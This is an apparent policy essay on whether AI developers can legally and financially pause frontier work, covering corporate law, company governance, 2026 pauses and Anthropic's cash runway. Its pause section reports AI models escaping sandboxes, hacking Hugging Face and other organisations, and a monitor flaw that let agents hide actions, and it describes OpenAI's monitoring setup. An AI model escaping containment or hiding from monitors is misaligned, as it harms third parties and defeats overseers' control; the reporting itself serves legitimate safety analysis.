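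A company that is running out of money still generally needs a shareholder vote to transfer substantially all its assets. Stream TV, an insolvent maker of 3D screens, agreed to hand its pledged assets to its secured creditors, although its charter required a majority of Class B shareholders to approve any such transfer. The Delaware Supreme Court held that section 271 contains no exception for failing companies, as the law firm Stradley Ronon explains. Legislators have since added a narrow exception for pledged property. Secured creditors who enforce their rights can now take it without a shareholder vote, and a board can agree to surrender it without one if it is worth no more than the debts it secures. A developer that wants to choose a careful buyer should therefore do so while it is solvent, because its lenders may choose the buyer if it becomes insolvent.

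### Taking a lower price from a safer buyer

Suppose two companies offer to buy a frontier developer for cash. One offers $90 billion and would run the models cautiously, while the other offers $100 billion and would release everything. If the developer were an ordinary Delaware company, its directors would have trouble accepting the lower offer.

In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the directors of Revlon, a cosmetics company, had tried to end a bidding war in favour of a friendly buyer, partly to protect the company's noteholders. The Delaware Supreme Court held that once a sale had become inevitable, the directors' job was to get shareholders the best price, and concern for anyone else was no longer a proper reason to favour a bidder. The same reasoning applies to concern for the public.

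*Revlon* does not oblige a board to put the company up for sale. In *Paramount v. Time* (1989), the same court let Time's directors turn down a very high offer and continue with their long-term plan. A merger paid for in shares may also fall outside *Revlon* if no single person or group controls the combined company, because shareholders can still hope for a takeover premium later. So even an ordinary developer could refuse the careless buyer, or merge with a careful one for shares if competition authorities allowed it. But it probably couldn't sell itself for cash and knowingly accept $10 billion less than it could get.

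It is less certain whether this binds a public benefit corporation. Section 365 requires directors to balance interests in managing the company's affairs, and it makes no exception for a company that is up for sale. On a natural reading, the board could accept the $90 billion bid if it had good evidence that the lower bidder was safer. Delaware's courts do not appear to have settled the question, and a cautious lawyer would warn the directors to expect a lawsuit. The directors would then need to show why they believed the lower bidder was safer, which we should want them to do even without a lawsuit.

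### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public, states that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts that majority at four of seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and so decides who fills the other three seats. Public investors buy Class A shares, which together carry at most 49.9% of that vote.

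A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, if they can't reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

These rules make a pause much easier than a sale or dissolution. The Trust's four directors could order a pause over the objections of the other three. The trustees could not order one themselves, and, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, they have no direct power to dismiss Amodei. They would have to elect directors willing to act. To sell or dissolve the company, the board must start the process and the founders must vote for it, and the charter may require further approvals. The public shareholders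 cannot stop any of this unless the founders are deadlocked.

The Trust may be weaker than it looks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who analyzed the S-1 closely in his newsletter thezvi, concludes that the founders can overrule it if Anthropic's employees, who have their own class of shares for certain special matters, vote with them. He adds that one of the Trust's four board seats is "trickier" than the others, which matters a good deal because the Trust's majority is only four to three. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety body. Its four current members are a global-health executive, a national-security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and one seat is empty.

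Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it may take decisions that "conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests and business performance", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The company adds that it has already restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and has never built image or video generators, which would have sold well, because it wanted the computing power for its research and safety priorities. Investors still paid $83 a share on 18 November, and the price opened at $111.50 the next day.

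Amodei went further on the day of the listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as promising not to bend to business pressure and to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe. This is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1 in thezvi, that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. But both positions are about what the company is willing to do. After Amodei's promise, Anthropic can hardly claim that it owes its shareholders an uninterrupted supply of new models.

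### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity and later added a profit-making arm. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. After the change, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

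The two attorneys general attached conditions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but may not serve as a director of the company. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of shareholders.

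Under that last condition, an OpenAI director who voted to release a model she thought unsafe because investors needed the revenue would be breaking the rules under which the company operates. Directors might disagree about whether a decision concerns safety, but a decision to halt a model because it may escape human control plainly does.

The committee's power has gaps. It expressly covers releases, but a model can also do damage during training or internal use. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board in October 2025, so they would largely have been overseeing themselves. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors who were not on the company's board. The Foundation can choose company directors who will propose a sale or dissolution, but its 26% stake may not be enough to approve one, since that normally takes a majority of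 the votes.

OpenAI may also try to loosen these terms. In June 2026 a critic of the arrangement told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure got in the way of a stock-market listing. If OpenAI did ask, and then argued that its investors would not let it stop, it would be citing pressure it had asked to be exposed to.

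### Meta and Google

Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a public benefit corporation, so the craigslist and *Revlon* cases are more relevant to them. But at both companies, founders can outvote all the other shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg holds roughly three-fifths of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half at Alphabet.

Zuckerberg could have Meta stop training frontier models and justify it as a way to save money, and a shareholder who objected would have no more success than the man who wanted floodlights. His control equally lets him refuse shareholders who want more restraint. The Straits Times notes that Meta pushed back for years against shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns.

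Google's frontier AI work is one part of a much larger business. Alphabet could sell or shut Google DeepMind without coming close to disposing of substantially all its assets, so its shareholders would probably have no vote, and it would still earn money from advertising. Of the large developers, Google and Meta have the weakest claim that corporate law or the fear of bankruptcy prevents them from stopping.

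### Law, contracts and votes

A company that says it can't stop may mean that the law forbids it, that its contracts make stopping expensive, or that its shareholders would refuse. People tend to confuse these, but "can't" is accurate only when the law forbids stopping.

Contracts are a serious obstacle for the firms that have promised to buy the most computing power. Anthropic's obligations come to $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. But a contract to rent computers does not oblige a company to train ever more dangerous models on them, and a company that breaks one usually has to pay compensation rather than perform. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract is "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it". Directors would have to weigh those damages, which could be large enough to ruin the company,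 like any other cost of stopping.

Shareholder opposition is a real obstacle to dissolving a company or selling it at a low price when ownership is spread among thousands of funds, most of which would vote no. It is a smaller obstacle to pausing, which doesn't require a shareholder vote, though shareholders might vote the directors out at the next annual meeting or sell to a bidder who would restart the work. Anthropic has largely closed off both routes. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company told investors its structure makes an unwanted merger or the removal of directors more difficult. Because the founders would hold a majority of the votes, a founder who says that the shareholders would never approve a sale is mostly predicting how he and the other six would vote.

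Directors can have the legal power to act and still be unable to use it in practice. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's charity dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, which it had every right to do. Within days nearly all of the roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back. It did so because it had nobody to run the company its way, not because a court or a duty to investors required it. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem if they elected a board to impose a pause that the founders and staff opposed.

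## What happened when AI developers paused in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their frontier work several times in 2026, so there is now some evidence about what a company loses by pausing. Most of these pauses followed incidents in which AI models got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. The longest pause for which either company has given a length is Anthropic's delay of its next model, which is due to last at least six weeks. Both companies kept selling their existing models throughout.

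A developer that says it has paused may have stopped any of several activities. One is pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Another is reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. A third is inference, or running a finished model, which developers do extensively for their own testing and research. A company can stop one of these and continue the others, or it can finish a model and not release it.

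| When (2026) | Developer | What it stopped or held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the summer | Anthropic | Wide access to Mythos Preview | No fixed period |
| July | OpenAI | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | Until each job met new security rules |
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
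| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Start date not given |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| From 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended |
| Autumn | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

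### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's models and data. According to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability in Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI had already seen signs of this kind of behaviour. In another post that month, it described a model that could work towards a goal for a long time. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but this one often kept looking for a way out. OpenAI had paused its internal use of the model.

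After the attack, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

OpenAI announced a broader slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own risk framework. During the two weeks, staff strengthened the research environments, tested them by attacking them, and extended model monitoring to more kinds of work.

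OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In the meantime it trained and tested models on a smaller scale, to see how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked. It started the large run on 28 August and began releasing Astra to selected customers six days later.

Some of the costs outlasted the two-week delay, because OpenAI will pay for its new monitoring system for as long as it uses it. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the inference it covered.

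### OpenAI's second stop

The August measures did not solve the problem. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

Some news reports, including NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, date this incident to 2 September, which is probably a typo for 20 September. OpenAI wrote in a post quoted by The Tribune that reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The wrong date would make the pause seem four weeks long.

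OpenAI spent part of those 11 days testing its own defences by having teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Some got out of sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. Before resuming frontier training, the company fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and cut that training off from the internet.

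At least one of these discoveries was useful to other people. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the bug in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them what it had found.

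Nobody outside OpenAI confirmed that its defences had become adequate. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that they had not verified the fixes.

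While training was still stopped, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Shelving the model may have been a bigger sacrifice than either training pause, since OpenAI had already paid to build it and could not sell it.

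### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview earlier in the year because of the model's hacking abilities, but its first known training pause came in the summer. On 30 July the company disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company then paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause covered the higher-risk environments in which models practise tasks during reinforcement learning. Anthropic told the public about it only at the end of August.

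The delay Dario Amodei announced on 30 November was different, because he said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November, but moved the start to January because it decided its security and alignment were not yet good enough for a model of that generation. (Alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend.) Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

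Amodei said that Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now transferring more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic is also setting up computing systems that should make it harder to steal a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to copy it.

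Several news reports confused this delay with another. The six-week delay applies to pretraining a model that does not exist yet. Separately, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect people trying to use a model for harm. Amodei gave no end date for that pause. He also said the company had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

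Customers have lost little so far. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic's current models remained available, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had updated its most powerful lines, Mythos and Fable, in recent months.

### The 14-day wait

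Amodei also announced that each time Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human guidance.

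There is good reason to worry about that speed. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that much of the acceleration came from AI's help, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If each new model speeds up work on the next, keeping it out of that work for a while should slow the cycle and give people time to examine the model first.

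But 14 days is very short. Amodei wants legislators to consider a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model can help to build the next one, so Anthropic is trying less than a quarter of the shortest period he proposes. The wait is also an experiment that the company can end. Its researchers can presumably keep using the previous model during it, so they will lose very little if the new model makes them only slightly faster than the old one did.

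### What the pauses cost

Both OpenAI and Anthropic say that pausing was costly. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September stop had a real competitive cost. Amodei also called Anthropic's delays to releases and internal use costly. These statements are plausible, but neither company has published a figure for lost revenue, and each has an interest in appearing to have made a sacrifice.

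The pauses do not seem to have driven investors away from OpenAI. On 29 September, nine days into its second stop and a day after news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Investors may not have agreed to that price, and the talks may have begun before the incident. Still, if OpenAI had thought an 11-day stop had wrecked its prospects, it would probably have sought the money at another time.

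Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, on the day it announced its delay. They closed at $106.45, which added more than $200 billion to the company's value. One day's share price is weak evidence that investors reward caution, or even that pausing does a company no financial harm.

The shares had been trading for only six days and had already moved by comparable amounts without any pause. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November, fell below the offer price of $83 on 24 November and touched $73.85 the next day, according to the German market report *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). By the last close before Amodei's essay they had recovered to about $92, roughly a quarter above that low. On 3 December they closed at $121.04.

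Some funds also had to buy Anthropic shares that day, regardless of what Amodei wrote. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, had said it would add Anthropic to its Global Standard Indexes as of the close on 30 November, the day of Amodei's announcement. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* confirms the date and explains that funds tracking an index must hold the companies in it. Before Anthropic listed, the bank Berenberg estimated that funds tracking the main indexes could buy more than $19 billion of its shares in the first month, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes*.

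It is hard to say how much of the rise came from index funds buying the shares. MSCI had given about ten days' notice, so traders could have bought early in the hope of selling to the funds, and some of the effect was probably in the price before Monday. Nolan reports that the shares were up roughly 7% when the market opened, which means that more than half of the day's gain came later. Index funds buying towards the close could explain that, but so could investors taking a few hours to read an essay of more than 4,000 words.

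Rumours may also have played a part. Over the preceding weekend, people in the industry said that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. The company did not confirm this, and some experts thought the claims overblown, but investors who believed them might have wanted to buy the shares. To isolate the effect of the delay, an analyst would have to compare Anthropic's rise with that day's movements in the market and in other AI companies, and with the normal movement of Anthropic's shares, which six days of trading are too few to establish.

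It seems safe to draw the weaker conclusion that large investors did not see the delay as a threat to the company's survival. If they had, they could have sold their shares to the index funds, which had to buy them.

Google released new models while Anthropic's pretraining was on hold. Those releases must have come from work that Google did months earlier, so they don't show how it responded to the delay. If Anthropic loses customers because it started pretraining late, it will probably lose them later in 2027, when its next model would otherwise have been ready.

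### Were these real pauses?

Many people who worry about AI were unimpressed by the 14-day wait and the six-week delay, which fell far short of what they wanted. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

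Sceptics objected that the pauses were short and partial, that the companies defined them for themselves, and that outsiders had little way to check them. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks, and the computing power, on the later stages of training them. If so, the company would be describing its ordinary production cycle as restraint.

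That suspicion is reasonable. A company that pauses pretraining on one model can use the same computers for reinforcement learning on another, which can also make a model more dangerous. Pausing pretraining alone therefore doesn't show that a company has slowed down. This objection applies less to OpenAI's pauses, which were shorter but covered reinforcement learning itself and, in September, evaluation as well.

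Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post replied that Anthropic had done more than delay a start date, since it was moving a significant number of researchers from building models to making them safe. This is the best evidence that the pause is real, because a company going through a normal cycle has no need to take more than 100 people off its model-building teams. A third commenter thought that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, somebody inside would expose it. That might happen, but employees who have just become rich from the company's stock-market listing may be slow to accuse it.

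Anthropic could settle much of this doubt fairly easily. Johnson reports that the company has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access". Pretraining a frontier model occupies a huge number of chips for a long time, so evaluators with that access should be able to tell whether it is happening. Anthropic could ask them to report in January how it had used its computers since November.

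The complaint that the developers set their own terms would be harder to answer. OpenAI decided which of its models counted as the most capable and when its defences were good enough to resume. Anthropic will decide whether it is satisfied in January. Leaving these judgments to the companies is some cause for concern, since OpenAI strengthened its research environments in August and a model got out in September.

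Amodei answers the criticism that six weeks is short by calling it "very substantial" in this industry. He says that the leading US companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, it would give up almost half of that lead by pausing for six weeks. It would give up between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over a Chinese rival.

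These figures probably overstate the loss. OpenAI, Anthropic's most important competitor, had also been delayed, having stopped reinforcement learning on some of its best models for about three and a half weeks in total since the summer. Anthropic may also recover some of the time later with more computing power. Amodei's argument also partly supports his critics, because if a lead is usually a few months, a company at the front can spend six weeks on safety and still expect to be among the leaders afterwards. It would have been reasonable to expect pauses of this length even from a developer that refused to fall behind.

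### From six weeks to a year

These were pauses in the ordinary sense, because the companies stopped some dangerous work for a time. In several cases they used the time to find and repair weaknesses. Two leading developers have now paused without an agreement with each other or a law that required it, so a leading developer cannot say that a pause of a few weeks is impossible or would destroy the business. By the standards that courts apply to duress and necessity, a short pause was an alternative open to these firms, and it let them avoid the failure they said they feared.

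Amodei (2026) announces a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He is referring to AI development as a whole. In the same sentence, he says that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop", which implies that the company is able to stop. He objects to a longer halt mainly because of what other developers would do in the meantime.

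A company that survived a six-week pause might not survive a year-long one, though. By Amodei's own estimate of the gaps between developers, a year would put Anthropic's models behind those of every serious American rival and perhaps level with the best Chinese ones. Customers who are happy to use a slightly old model in January might have stopped using it by the following November. Investors who held their shares on 30 November expected training to resume in the new year, and nobody knows what they would have paid for a company that planned to train nothing until 2028.

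Anthropic was also unusually well placed to pause. It had raised about $107 billion from its public offering and a private sale of shares less than two weeks before it announced the delay. A smaller developer, or one that was running out of cash and already behind, might find even a short pause harder.

These pauses also did not test the problem that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, when nearly all the staff threatened to leave. In 2026 the chief executives supported the pauses, and everyone involved could expect to resume work on the next model within weeks. During a year-long pause, researchers might well leave for a competitor. Even if they stayed, the company would have to use revenue from aging models to pay them and to pay for the computers it had promised to rent.

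## Could a developer leave the frontier and stay solvent?

A developer that gave up frontier training for good could still sell its finished models. Customers would keep paying to use them for tasks such as writing software and answering questions until something better or cheaper came along. Narrowing in this way carries the same financial risk as pausing and never resuming. The company's survival depends on how much it earns from its existing models, how quickly customers leave, and how much it has already promised to spend.

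Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares in November 2026, so outsiders can now use a frontier developer's own figures to test whether it could leave the frontier and stay solvent.

### What a finished model earns

Developers earn most of their money from inference. Businesses usually pay by the token, while individuals pay a monthly subscription. Developers spend that revenue on the computers that serve customers, on sales staff and the cloud companies that resell their models, and on research, including training the next model.

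In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), it spent about 15 cents of each dollar on serving paying customers and another 19 cents on partner fees and marketing, which left 66 cents. A year earlier, it had only two cents left. Anthropic also spent at least $5.9 billion, or 36 cents per dollar of revenue, on computing for training, research and its staff's use of Claude.

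Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million over those six months. If it had spent nothing on that research computing, and nothing else had changed, it would have made an operating profit of more than $5 billion.

Those margins may overstate how profitable the business is. Anthropic had more demand than its computers could handle, so it was running them close to full. In the third quarter it had to rent extra capacity at short notice, which costs far more. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that revenue rose to $17.0 billion that quarter, but the company still made an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on $5 billion of short-term computing and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. A developer that stopped training, however, could have used its research computers to serve customers and might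 not have needed to rent any.

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had both made the same claim about their businesses before there were public accounts to check it. In August 2025, Altman told reporters that OpenAI made a profit on inference and would be very profitable if it didn't have to pay for training. In an interview that month with Stripe co-founder John Collison, Amodei suggested thinking of each model as a separate company. In his illustration, a model costs $100 million to train and earns $200 million the next year, but the developer still reports a loss because it is by then spending $1 billion on the next model.

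Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the industry, was less impressed. It estimated that during GPT-5's few months as OpenAI's flagship in late 2025, the company's revenue covered the cost of running its models, but that the gross profit was less than OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5 came out. The model wasn't the flagship for long enough to earn that money back.

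This is a good reason to doubt that frontier AI is a good business, but it doesn't show that a developer must keep training new models. The money spent on GPT-5 was gone whether or not OpenAI built another model, and revenue from the finished model could still cover its running costs. For a company that plans to rely on its old models for income, the more worrying part of Epoch's finding is that their peak earning period is short.

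### Anthropic's cash

Nearly all of Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss for the first half of 2026 was an accounting charge, so the headline figure makes the company sound closer to collapse than it was. Anthropic had borrowed money by issuing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. As the company's value rose, the right to swap became more valuable, and accounting rules required Anthropic to record the increase as a loss. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) puts the charge, which also covers some similar instruments, at $72.4 billion. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) wrongly attributes the loss mainly to computing costs, which totaled about $9 billion for the period.

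Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent over the half-year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in thezvi. He also writes that it has $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion of computing commitments.

The first of these figures holds up. On 30 June Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives $95.6 billion and $36.3 billion for 30 September, so the total had barely changed. Anthropic still had most of the $141.1 billion that investors had put in since its founding.

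The share sale then nearly doubled the September balance. The banks later used an option to buy more shares, raising the proceeds above the $107 billion first reported. Anthropic (2026) says it received about $91.6 billion from the public offering, before fees, and about $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Adding these proceeds to the September balance gives roughly $250 billion.

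### The computing contracts

The $800 billion figure was a reasonable sum of the deals that Anthropic named in its October prospectus, which left the total blank. In November the company gave the total as $895.4 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) reports a later total of about $900.9 billion. National Law Review notes that the November figure excludes $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic might pay under agreements with no fixed price.

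Not all of this money is due soon, and Anthropic can escape some of it. CNN Chile reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, while the rest stretches to 2045. The largest contracts look like this:

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year leases, some starting in 2027 | Only on default |
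| Google | About $121 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, from early 2027, on 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches |
| Microsoft | At least $45 billion | May 2033 | Mostly no |
| Nscale | Up to $45 billion | 2033 | Mostly no |
| Lambda | About $41 billion | 2034 | Partly |

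If a company stopped training, the Amazon and SpaceXAI contracts would affect it very differently. Anthropic must pay Amazon the $110 billion even if it leaves the computers idle. Its contract with Google works the same way, and CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* quotes Anthropic's description: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, rents computers with Nvidia chips to Anthropic. According to the prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times (2026), the price is about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic could therefore stop paying its largest monthly bill by mid-2027.

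### How fast would customers leave?

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. This is the financial argument in its simplest form, and it has some merit. By rough counts, a different developer has taken the lead in overall capability about every seven weeks, and the best models that anyone can download trail the frontier by about four months. (Amodei puts the Chinese developers, who make many of those models, somewhat further behind.) A developer that stopped would soon be selling something that customers could get elsewhere for little more than the cost of the computers that run it.

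Prices would fall too. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, released two months earlier.

Business customers appear to switch quickly. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) cites data from Ramp, which tracks corporate spending. In September, GPT-6 Astra accounted for about 13% of the AI spending Ramp tracked, although OpenAI had only just begun to release it. Anthropic's Claude Fable accounted for about 8%. Meta, one of Anthropic's biggest customers, was also looking to use Claude less as its own models improved.

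Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 but grew by only 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to a period when its models compared badly with OpenAI's, though he also mentions seasonal effects. Sales still rose by $5.4 billion that quarter, but customers had good reason to expect a better Claude soon, and they got one in September. If Anthropic announced that it would never make another frontier model, a bank choosing which AI to build its systems around would probably choose a different one.

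Many customers don't need the newest model, however. A company that uses AI to sort invoices or summarise calls gains little from a model that can prove new theorems, and it may have spent months testing its software with the model it has. Khaleej Times also reports a Capgemini study in which 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models, which anyone can download, over the next year because AI was costing more than they had budgeted. Those models are usually somewhat behind the frontier, so these customers evidently don't insist on the best model.

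A developer that narrows could easily satisfy customers who will accept last year's model, but it would be hard to charge them much because several other companies can offer something just as good. To keep them, the developer would have to compete on price, reliability and service, as most software companies do. Narrowing rules out frontier training, but the developer could still improve its smaller models and make them cheaper to run.

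### A runway calculation

A company's runway is how long its cash will last. For a developer that has stopped frontier training, it is the cash divided by the gap between monthly fixed costs and the margin on whatever revenue remains. The calculation below applies this to Anthropic, using these assumptions:

1. Anthropic stops frontier training on 1 January 2027 with $240 billion. This is its September balance plus the share-sale proceeds, less about $10 billion for fees and anything it spends before then.
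2. It pays $9 billion a month for computing, the average under the published schedule from January 2027 to the end of 2030. The schedule starts lower, so this slightly shortens the runway.
3. It pays $1 billion a month for staff, security and everything else. Its expenses other than computing averaged about $1.7 billion a month in the first nine months of 2026, but that includes partner fees, which the fifth assumption covers, and large charges that it didn't pay in cash.
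4. Revenue starts at $6.75 billion a month, which matches the annual rate of $81 billion that Anthropic reported for the end of October.
5. Anthropic keeps 80 cents of each dollar after partner fees and marketing. Serving customers costs nothing extra, because the computers are already in the $9 billion.
6. Customers leave slowly, so that revenue falls by 3% a month, or quickly, so that it falls by 10% a month. The first means losing about 31% of revenue in a year and the second about 72%. Both rates are guesses, since no leading developer has ever stopped.
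7. Anthropic raises no more money, earns no interest and can't rent its spare computers to anyone else.

In the first month Anthropic would pay out $10 billion and keep $5.4 billion of its revenue, so it would lose $4.6 billion. If no customers left, it could go on like that for 52 months. As customers do leave, the monthly loss grows, and adding up the months gives these results:

| What happens to the contracts | Slow loss of customers | Fast loss of customers |
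|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pays them all | 36 months | 29 months |
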